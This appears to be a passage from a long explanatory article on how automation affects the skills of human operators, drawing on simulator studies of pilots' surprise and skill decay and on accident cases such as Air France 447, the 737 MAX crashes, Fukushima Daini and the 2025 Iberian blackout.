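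In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. One explanation is that people keep a movement for a long time once they have practised it until it needs no thought, but sooner lose the habit of working out what comes next, which takes deliberate thought on every flight. Differences in practice may also matter, since most of Casner's pilots still sometimes flew by hand and none of them used beacons.

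Bainbridge expected people who only monitor a process to lose both their manual skill and their working knowledge of it. These pilots seem to have lost more of their working knowledge, which they would need to handle an unforeseen fault.

### Faults without an alarm

Casner and colleagues then introduced three instrument faults without warning. They also switched off the system that normally announces such faults, so the pilots had to notice them unaided. In one fault, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another, the pilot's heading indicator was wrong. In both cases, correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third fault, every airspeed reading was wrong, as happened before the loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The table gives the results as numbers of pilots out of 16.

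| Response | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Flew into trouble | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but noticing the faults did not prevent flying errors. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who never looked at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who looked. Most pilots followed the faulty instrument even though the flight director was accurate.

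Fifteen pilots diagnosed the airspeed fault and 15 came close to a stall, so most of those who diagnosed it either did so too late or could not turn the diagnosis into the right action. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

Seven pilots said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggested that the failures airlines rehearse are few and familiar, and that this practice does not carry over to others.

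About every two minutes before and between the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5 per cent of the time when they navigated by beacon. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

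Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep these abilities by following the flight while the computer does the work, and lose them by daydreaming. The correlations fit that account, but they would also appear if less conscientious pilots daydreamed more and prepared less. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues recommended more active monitoring and more practice, but doubted whether people can learn to watch a system attentively when it hardly ever fails.

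### Hours and recent practice

The pilots in this experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. At ten hours per flight, that would be about 62 flights, with the landings shared among the crew. At 90 minutes per flight, it would be more than 400. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of how often a pilot has recently done the difficult parts of flying.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand on raw data. Half flew long-haul routes and half short-haul, with equal numbers of captains and first officers in each group. The long-haul pilots followed the landing path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

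This result appears to conflict with Casner's finding that hand flying survives without regular practice. But Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path, which could reveal a loss of precision long before it became dangerous. An earlier study of airline pilots' manual handling and recent flying, by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), falls between these results. Casner and colleagues describe its finding as rustiness, with few errors that would matter in operation. Together, these experiments suggest that hand flying declines gradually and that a good pilot has some precision to spare. A long-haul pilot will usually land safely by hand, but with less margin for gusts, fatigue or a second fault.

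The kind of experience also matters. *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how airline pilots and test pilots, who fly aircraft in unusual conditions for a living, dealt with unreliable airspeed readings and wind shear, a sudden change of wind speed or direction. Zheng and colleagues concluded that airline pilots in particular need to practise manual flight, and that a changing environment may put more pressure on a pilot than a failed system does.

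Experience helps pilots doubt an instrument. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fed the cockpit false satellite positions. This is a systemic failure because the receiver works as designed but receives a false signal. Novices often kept trusting the satellite position when other signs contradicted it, although the student pilots reported less confidence. Experienced pilots were more cautious and more likely to radio someone when unsure. But all the pilots seem to have first assumed that an instrument was broken, and when the signs were ambiguous, even experienced pilots sometimes interpreted them to fit what they already believed.

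### When the emergency is a surprise

Airlines usually train and test pilots on standard emergencies that the pilots know are coming. A pilot who expects an engine failure has the response ready and only needs to carry it out, without first having to do what Klein calls recognising the situation.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots rehearse regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots coped well when each event occurred as it does in training. When the event surprised them, they took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. Casner and his colleagues did not report checking that the pilots were surprised, so some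 may have partly expected an emergency.

Later experiments focused on stalls. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is already sinking, before leveling the wings and adding power as needed. On many airliners, a device shakes the control column as a warning.

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (2014), Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on this procedure and then asked them to fly an approach to an airport in Washington, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet the simulator produced a tailwind that rose to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft. All the pilots agreed or strongly agreed that the event had surprised them.

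All 45 pilots recovered from the stall, but only 10 followed the whole procedure. Only 19 kept the nose down until the warning stopped, the step that ends the stall. About half tried to level the wings too early, and nearly half used the rudder pedals, which the procedure leaves out on purpose. One pilot let the aircraft roll to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet in a stall that began about 1,950 feet above the ground.

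Surprise was probably not the only cause. The procedure was new to the industry, and the older one had taught pilots to add power and lose as little height as possible. When Schroeder and colleagues later trained the same pilots with announced stalls, many were not proficient on the first attempt either. The experiment did not include an announced version of the same stall for comparison with the surprise one.

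*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared how pilots recovered from expected and unexpected stalls. Twenty airline pilots had a short refresher in a Dutch simulator, and then each flew the same stall twice. In one run, the pilots knew that the stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had told them that the stall exercises were over and that the next part would be about illusions of movement. The stall then began while the pilot was looking away to rate their motion sickness. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

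The researchers checked four actions: disconnecting the automatic thrust early, lowering the nose before doing anything else, keeping the nose down enough to avoid a second warning, and adjusting the trim, which takes the load off the control column. No pilot did better when surprised than in the announced stall. Six did equally well, six missed one more action, three missed two more, and five missed three more. On average, pilots missed 1.35 more of the four actions when surprised.

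Every pilot in both stall experiments recovered without a dangerous loss of height, and so met the minimum standard for offsetting a failure, which is avoiding disaster. But many failed to follow the procedure correctly within an hour or so of hearing it explained. One of Landman's pilots said that he "had to think for a moment and regain control". Another said that he had pictured a different task and had to switch. Both knew the response but did not immediately see that it applied.

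### Surprise and startle

Researchers distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it can come on slowly and quietly. Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The person flinches and their heart rate rises. Either can occur without the other. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation for what is happening before acting, while a startled one may be briefly unable to think clearly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has warned that pilots may discard well-learned procedures and do whatever comes to mind first.

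In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. In a simulated light aircraft, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights, most of which contained an event such as a lightning strike, shifting cargo or a false stall warning. While flying, they listened to spoken numbers and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Pilots who reported more startle took longer to respond to the numbers, but reported surprise made no significant difference.

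This is compatible with the stall experiment. The number task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, while a surprised pilot's difficulty is finding the right explanation. A pilot can sort odd numbers from even ones quickly while misreading the state of the aircraft. The results suggest that calming exercises and training in diagnosis address different problems.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether surprise worsens pilots' performance. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (2025), Peng, Niu and colleagues cite one experiment in which pilots landed successfully less often after an unexpected engine failure than after an expected one, and another in which expectation made no significant difference. They proposed that the urgency of the event and the pilot's familiarity with the scenario explain the disagreement,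 and tested trainees with about 240 hours of experience. In a familiar single-engine aircraft, the trainees strayed slightly further from their assigned speed, height and heading during a stall than during an instrument fault. In a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, an engine failure had a much larger effect.

The comparison somewhat artificially favours their hypothesis, because a stall, unlike a blank display, pushes an aircraft off its assigned height whatever the pilot does. The urgent events and the trainees also differed between the two aircraft, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of familiarity.

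### Practising without knowing what comes next

If training fails because it tells pilots what to expect, one remedy is to stop telling them. The same Dutch research group compared two ways of practising by splitting 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was unfamiliar to most of them. Each group dealt with engine and rudder failures over 14 practice runs, which took about half an hour.

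The predictable group knew which fault was coming and repeated each one several times in a row. For the varied group, the researchers mixed up the order and changed the side of the failure, its timing and the wind. Before the first run of each pair, they told these pilots only that something would fail, and they explained the fault afterward. The varied group took longer to identify faults during practice, so an instructor might have thought their training was going worse.

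The researchers then set a harder problem to see what the practice had taught. When one engine loses power, the other swings and rolls the aircraft. The pilot resists this with the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll, but both need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots in this aircraft, the uneven thrust overpowers them, and adding power makes the roll worse. In the test, the right engine dropped to 40 per cent of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing with both faults. A pilot could land by keeping the speed up or by coming down steeply with little power, and reducing power on the good engine helped.

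Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four lost control in the air and four landed somewhere else. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the good engine averaged 19 per cent of full power in the varied group and 56 per cent in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power.

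The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the failed systems or in an ordinary steering test. The varied group seems to have learned why the aircraft behaved as it did, and could apply that understanding to a new situation.

Varied practice improved pilots' understanding of uneven thrust, but there is no evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. In another surprise test, the speed indicator slowly began to read too low, a problem unrelated to the practice. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test also came straight after the practice, so it did not measure what the pilots would remember six months later.

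Some changes to training have had smaller effects. Instructors disagree about whether pilots should practise stalls by flying through the warnings into a full stall, since that might teach them to ignore warnings. Landman, Mol and colleagues, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, trained 20 airline pilots this way. Another 20 took over a paused simulator with the warning already active and recovered at once. In a surprise stall afterwards, the two groups reacted in 2.4 and 2.5 seconds. Those who had flown into the stalls pushed the nose down less violently than they had before training, but felt more time pressure. They were also slightly better at telling a real stall from a false one, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The results did not support the worry about bad habits, but neither method was clearly better.

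Another approach is to teach pilots a response that works when they know only that something is wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study in which some crews learned to call out five steps: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80 per cent, level the wings, analyse the problem, and choose what to do. The first steps are an example of what Bainbridge called overlearned responses, which give the pilot time to think.

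### What pilots do when nobody is testing them

The samples are small. Six of Casner's 16 pilots (38 per cent) flew the wrong heading after the missed approach, but with so few pilots the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent. The experiments are better evidence that experienced pilots make such errors than of how often they make them.

Casner's pilots were paid volunteers, and pilots who doubt their skills may be less likely to volunteer. Haslbeck and Hoermann avoided much of this problem by selecting pilots at random. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. They assumed that the pilots had once been good at beacon navigation and had lost the ability. This is likely, but the experiment did not measure the loss.

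Pilots in a simulator know that researchers are watching and that something will probably go wrong. They should therefore be more alert than in the ninth hour of an ordinary flight, so the tests may underestimate how long pilots take to notice a fault at work. Landman's group had to give pilots a false story about the second half of the session to keep them from expecting the fault. Fear is harder to reproduce than surprise. The pilots reported about the same anxiety in the surprise and announced stalls, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both. A real stall near the ground would presumably frighten them more.

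Other features of the tests make pilots look worse than they are. In the 2014 experiment, the second pilot worked for the researchers and followed instructions but never pointed out a mistake. Chen's pilots flew alone. On an airline flight, a colleague might notice a missed descent or read out the correct altimeter. Schroeder's tailwind was far stronger than pilots normally meet, because with a weaker one they would probably have recovered before the aircraft stalled. The experiment therefore excluded early recovery by design, although that is also part of a pilot's skill.

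## Accidents and rescues

Seven real emergencies that investigators examined in detail differ in how obvious the failure was, how long people had to respond and how recently they had practised the skill they needed. The emergencies range from one on an airliner over the Atlantic to one in Spain's power grid.

### Two crews with about four minutes

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when its airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked its speed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling it. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigators. All 228 people on board died.

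The crew could hardly have missed the first failure, because an alarm sounded and the speed displays disagreed. The captain was on his rest break, so two copilots had to deal with it. The probes cleared within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have flown on if the crew had kept its pitch and power roughly where they were. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

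Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which begins with setting a safe pitch and power. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft left its normal flying limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. When the captain returned, a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was already in the stall that lasted until impact.

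The automation then made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected readings that low. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At times the flight director also reappeared with marks that called for a climb. A sensor fault had started the emergency, but the equipment that then misled the crew was working as designed.

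According to *Flying*, the investigators described the pilots as "completely surprised" and said they ended in a "total loss of cognitive control". The crew did not have to give up one goal for another. They needed to recognise what was happening, and better hand flying would have helped only if it had prevented the stall. Their early mistakes were not unusual, since nearly all the pilots in Casner's study set off a stall warning after the same kind of fault.

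Earlier that year, on 15 January, a US Airways Airbus A320 struck a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

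The engines failed, but the automation kept working. The pilots saw the birds, heard the thumps and felt the engines lose thrust. First officer Jeffrey Skiles began the checklist for a double engine failure, but it was written for an aircraft at cruising height, and the crew completed only about a third of it.

Sullenberger sacrificed the aircraft to protect the people in it. Landing on a runway might have saved both, but if he had tried and fallen short, the plane would have crashed among buildings. He told the board he had not turned back to LaGuardia because "I cannot afford to be wrong," ABC7 New York reported.

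The investigators tested turning back to an airport in an Airbus simulator. The pilots knew what would happen and turned as soon as the engines failed. Eight of 15 usable runs ended on a runway. In one further test the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, as a real crew might while working out what had happened, and did not reach the airport. The NTSB cautioned, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that an immediate turn left out the time needed to recognise the bird strike and choose a course of action. In the National Research Council's terms, the time available for turning back was probably less than 35 seconds, and the time required may have been that long. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB had concluded ditching was safer than trying to reach an airport.

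One of Captain Sullenberger's most useful actions was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, long before he would have reached that step in the checklist. This kept the flight computers fully powered and preserved the stall protection that the Air France crew lost a few months later. Sullenberger let the speed fall below his target during the descent, and the protection limited how far the nose could rise just before touchdown. His skill clearly helped, and so did the automation he had kept running.

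The two crews had about the same amount of time. Sullenberger's airline had taught ditching only in the classroom, but his task was closer to what he did every week, because every landing requires judging height and controlling pitch. The Air France copilots did not understand their situation and had to do something they had never practised.

### Automation that pushed the wrong way

MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, turned the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a faulty sensor and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Both crashes began with false sensor data and were systemic failures.

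*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, describes MCAS as undisclosed. The pilots had never learned to respond quickly when it malfunctioned, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

As soon as the aircraft left the ground, the control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' speed and height displays disagreed. MCAS started only after the crew had raised the flaps. It turned the tailplane for up to about ten seconds, stopped when a pilot corrected it, and began again five seconds later. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise this as runaway trim, a known fault in which the tailplane's motor keeps turning, and to cut the motor's power. But the motor kept stopping and starting, and the crew were already trying to diagnose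 the other alarms. The Lion Air captain corrected the trim more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived.

The Ethiopian crew knew more about MCAS because regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for countering it, but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The pilots cut power to the motor that moves the tailplane, as instructed. By then, with the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, apparently to raise the nose, but this also let MCAS push it down again.

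Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB replied that a crew who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. It also said that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had sent airlines information on MCAS four months before the crash. The BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated.

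National interests may have influenced the emphasis, since Boeing is American and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state. But the two main positions are compatible, because MCAS can have caused the emergency even if a crew that did everything promptly could have survived it. The National Research Council's warning about using the median response time applies here, since a designer who relies on pilots as the safeguard also has to consider slower crews.

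### Operators with time to think

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc pierced the wing, opened a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes many system failures. The engine had obviously failed, but the extent of the damage was unclear. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed one fault after another, each with its own procedure.

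The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they worked through the messages, which took about 50 minutes. This delayed their return but helped them understand the damage. They chose not to follow some of the instructions. One was to move fuel between tanks, but the pilots left it where it was because they doubted that the damaged pipes and pumps could move it safely. They calculated that they would have about 100 metres of runway to spare, and they landed safely an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst.

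The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the ATSB praised the crew for working as a competent team within standard procedures. The crew's skill mattered, particularly in deciding which instructions to ignore. They also had advantages that few other crews would. Five pilots were on the flight deck, including two extra captains there for a check flight, and the other three engines kept running.

The staff of the Fukushima Daini nuclear power station in Japan had days to respond to their emergency. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, all four reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But a shut-down reactor still produces heat, and the tsunami flooded pumps and electrical equipment used to carry this heat to the sea. *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* reports that three of the four reactors lost all their normal means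 of removing this heat. One external power line survived, so operators could still read their instruments and inject water by other means. This gave them more time, but pressure in the reactor containments kept rising.

Only one of the eight buildings that held the heat exchangers and their pumps had escaped damage, and it was cooling reactor 3. The reconnaissance teams proposed running cables from its power supply to the other three reactors, which would have restored their cooling fairly quickly. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* recounts that the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, refused because the extra load might disable the one cooling system that worked. He ordered motors, cables and truck-mounted generators from other sites instead. This was an unusual sacrifice decision because Masuda accepted more hours of danger at three reactors to avoid risking all four.

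Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, and Masuda changed the order of repairs when pressure in one reactor's containment began rising faster than in the others. Within four days, all the reactors reached cold shutdown, a stable state in which the water no longer boils. No automatic system could have rebuilt the cooling, so this case is the best evidence among the seven that having operators led to a better outcome than having none would have.

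The outcome at Daini is weaker evidence that its staff were better than those at Fukushima Daiichi, a few kilometres up the coast, where three reactors melted down. Daiichi was hit by a higher wave and lost nearly all its power, including the supply to its instruments. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) examines why the earthquake and tsunami affected the five nuclear plants on that coast differently. Daini's staff also had some luck, because the earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when many more people were on site than there would have been at night.

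### Calming one hazard and feeding another

At 12.33 on 28 April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to about 55 million people. In the half hour before, grid operators had successfully dealt with a different problem, but their remedy had raised the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*).

The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Producing it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which changes little, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current falls by half, the line absorbs a quarter as much but produces about the same amount. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage, and operators often switch some off at night so that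 the rest carry more current.

At 12.03, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to swing rhythmically. The swings lasted about five minutes, and investigators later traced them to the controls of a single renewable power plant. A second episode began at 12.19 and lasted about three minutes. It followed a familiar pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe. Large swings can damage equipment or split a grid apart, so operators at Red Eléctrica, the company that runs the Spanish grid, took four steps to damp them.

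| Step | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnected ten transmission lines | Strengthen the network | Raised it, because each line carried less current |
| Cut exports to France | Reduce long-distance power flows | Raised it, because lines across Spain carried less current |
| Disconnected some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | Support the voltage when it dipped, and improve damping | Raised it directly |
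| Set a direct-current link to France to a fixed flow | Damp the swings | No direct effect |

Bialek and the investigators agree that the steps raised the voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, says the steps successfully damped the oscillations and naturally led to a voltage increase that stayed within the operating range. The operators were following a procedure agreed between Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, which Red Eléctrica (2025) defends as having worked well for years. They were therefore correctly applying a skill they had recently used, but the procedure dealt with one hazard at a time.

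After the second episode, the operators had about ten minutes of apparent calm. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), the swings had died away one minute before the blackout, and the main network was under 420 kilovolts, below the Spanish limit of 435. Operators had begun reconnecting reactors, which helped steady the voltage. But staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12.32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Some were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, during the swings, as Power Magazine notes.

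The voltage display could not show how little protection remained. Only ten conventional power stations were available to adjust the voltage continuously, fewer than usual, and a replacement the operators had called in did not connect in time. Several of the ten absorbed less than three-quarters of the reactive power the operators requested. Most wind and solar plants in Spain could not help, because the rules tied their reactive power to their output instead of to the voltage. Some plants' protective switches were also set to disconnect them at voltages the rules required them to withstand.

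The collapse took less than a minute and a half. Plants began to disconnect shortly after 12:32. Three large groups followed at 12:32:57, 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, removing 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, a total of 2,010 megawatts in about 20 seconds. Each loss reduced the current on the lines and took away plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. When the frequency fell, automatic equipment cut off customers. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it reduced the current on the lines and raised the voltage again. The investigators calculated that keeping those customers connected would not have saved the grid.

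Nobody could have switched reactors by hand fast enough to stop the Spanish collapse. People could have made a difference, if at all, in the ten minutes before it, when every reading was still within limits. Better equipment would have helped more. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Portugal, whose renewable plants above 1 megawatt help to control voltage, had no voltage problem until the Spanish collapse spread to it. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel identified ineffective voltage control in Spain as the key phenomenon, so the operators' steps to damp the swings were one contribution among several. Nobody knows what would have happened if the operators had let the swings continue.

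### Visibility, time and recent practice

| Case | How visible the failure was | Time available | How recent the needed skill was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Disconnection obvious, stall not recognised | Under a minute to avoid the stall, 4 min 23 s in all | No training in hand flying at high altitude | All died |
| US Airways 1549 | Obvious | About 3.5 minutes, and under 35 seconds to turn back | Landing practised constantly, ditching taught in class | All survived |
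| Lion Air 610 | Many alarms, cause hidden | Minutes | Never taught | All died |
| Ethiopian 302 | Many alarms, cause partly known | Six minutes from take-off | Written instructions, no formal training | All died |
| Qantas 32 | Obvious, extent unclear | Nearly two hours | Checklists and landings practised regularly | All survived |
| Fukushima Daini | Obvious after inspection | Days | Routine repair work on a scale nobody had rehearsed | Reactors safe |
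| Iberian blackout | Swings obvious, loss of voltage margin hidden | About ten quiet minutes, then under 90 seconds | Damping procedure used that day, too slow by hand for the voltage | Grid collapsed |

In each rescue, the operators knew what they had lost, while in each disaster the automation or the readings hid the most important problem. Time alone does not explain the difference, since the Air France crew had more time than the crew over New York. Recent practice helped when the visible problem was also the real one. In Spain, it helped with the swings but not with the voltage.

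### Why the same errors return

Strauch (2017), in *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, examined why operators made identical errors with automation in transport accidents spread over 30 years, even though designers, regulators and employers had time to learn from the earlier ones. He reviewed accident reports, regulators' studies and research on expertise, and attributed the repeated errors to the way automation, expertise and training combine.

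Designers build automated systems with more functions than operators need and with displays that can hide what the system is doing. Employers have limited time and money for training, so courses leave out part of how the system behaves. Operators have to learn the rest at work, where unusual modes seldom appear, so many never learn them. The effect of a system therefore depends on how expert its operators are, which depends on their training. A company that adds a function without adding training leaves its operators less expert in the system they now have.

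Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lose skills through lack of practice, Strauch's may never have had them, so a refresher course would not help. The 737 MAX fits his argument closely, because Boeing added a function and did not tell pilots about it. The Air France copilots fit it too, because their training had not covered flying by hand after the autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude. Daini does not fit, because its staff were replacing flooded machinery and did not need to understand an obscure mode of it.

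Identical errors 30 years apart show that such errors still happen, but not that they are as common as before. If training had cut an error to a tenth of its former rate, the remaining accidents would still look like the old ones. Airlines also fly far more than they did in the 1980s. Strauch's recommendation to match a system's design to the expertise operators can be expected to have, and to train them to that level, does not depend on how common the errors are. He thought that testing the idea would require studying representative operators using realistic systems, perhaps by observing them at work.

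### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Readers of accident reports already know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Better recorders cannot fix this. When the NTSB released its simulator results, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that Sullenberger could have made it back to LaGuardia safely. That is true only if he had turned back at once. In the same article, Airbus agreed that a return was technically feasible but still thought the pilots had made the right decision.

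Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a choice. The Qantas crew's 50 minutes of circling seem patient and wise because they landed. Investigators later found signs that fuel had briefly caught fire inside the wing. If the fire had spread, the same 50 minutes would probably appear in textbooks as a fatal delay, even though the crew would have had the same information when they chose to wait. Similarly, the ten minutes of calm in Spain look like a wasted opportunity only to someone who knows what happened at 12.33.

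Investigators try to keep blame out of their findings. The BEA states that it does not apportion blame, and ENTSO-E's panel left liability to the authorities. Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026, and Bialek, writing that August, reported no results. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which were unaffected, led the 49-member panel, but it also included people from both Red Eléctrica and the regulator. These members gave the panel knowledge it needed, but an outsider cannot easily judge how they influenced the wording.

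Investigators are also more likely to report on a crash than on a fault that the crew handled. If 1,000 crews met the same fault, and 990 dealt with it without trouble while ten crashed, investigators would write ten long reports on the crashes and perhaps one on a famous landing. A reader of those reports would think that crews rarely succeed, when 99 per cent had coped. The seven cases here are famous, so the pattern in the table is worth looking for in other evidence, but these cases alone cannot establish it. Measuring how often crews handle faults on ordinary flights requires operating records.

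Investigators also cannot replay an event with other people at the controls. The closest thing to a replay was a flight on the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The control column shook, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the tailplane motor, trimmed by hand and finished the flight. They then left an incomplete entry in the aircraft's log, and mechanics did not repair the fault.

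That flight proves that pilots who knew nothing about MCAS could survive it, but not that they were more skilled than the crew who died the next morning. The surviving crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch what the tailplane was doing.

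## What everyday records show

Accident reports leave out ordinary flights, but airlines can observe those flights to learn how often crews meet a fault and cope with it. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers ride along on a sample of normal flights and record the problems each crew meets and how well it handles them. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, used audits of 9,155 flights worldwide to study cockpit automation.

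### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights, or about 1,830. Crews normally dealt with malfunctions by following a checklist. The working group also reviewed 26 accidents. Investigators had named a malfunction as a factor in 15 per cent of them, or about four.

The two figures measure different things. The observers counted any malfunction that could complicate the flight, while the investigators counted only those that contributed to the accident. The working group had also selected accidents that involved the way crews controlled the flight path. The lower figure for accidents therefore doesn't mean that malfunctions make flying safer, and comparing the two figures is of little use for judging how dangerous a malfunction is. But the observers' figure does show how much successful work the accident reports leave out.

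The 20 per cent covers all the equipment on the aircraft, so it is not a rate of automation failure. It would also miss a systemic failure in which nothing had broken.

The audits also cannot show how rarely crews fail. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in n attempts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in n. So even if crews coped on all 1,830 flights, their true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,830, or about one in 600. If crews failed that often, and one flight in five had a malfunction, about one flight in 3,000 would end badly, which is far more often than airlines experience. The audits show that crews normally cope, but measuring how reliably they cope would take many more flights.

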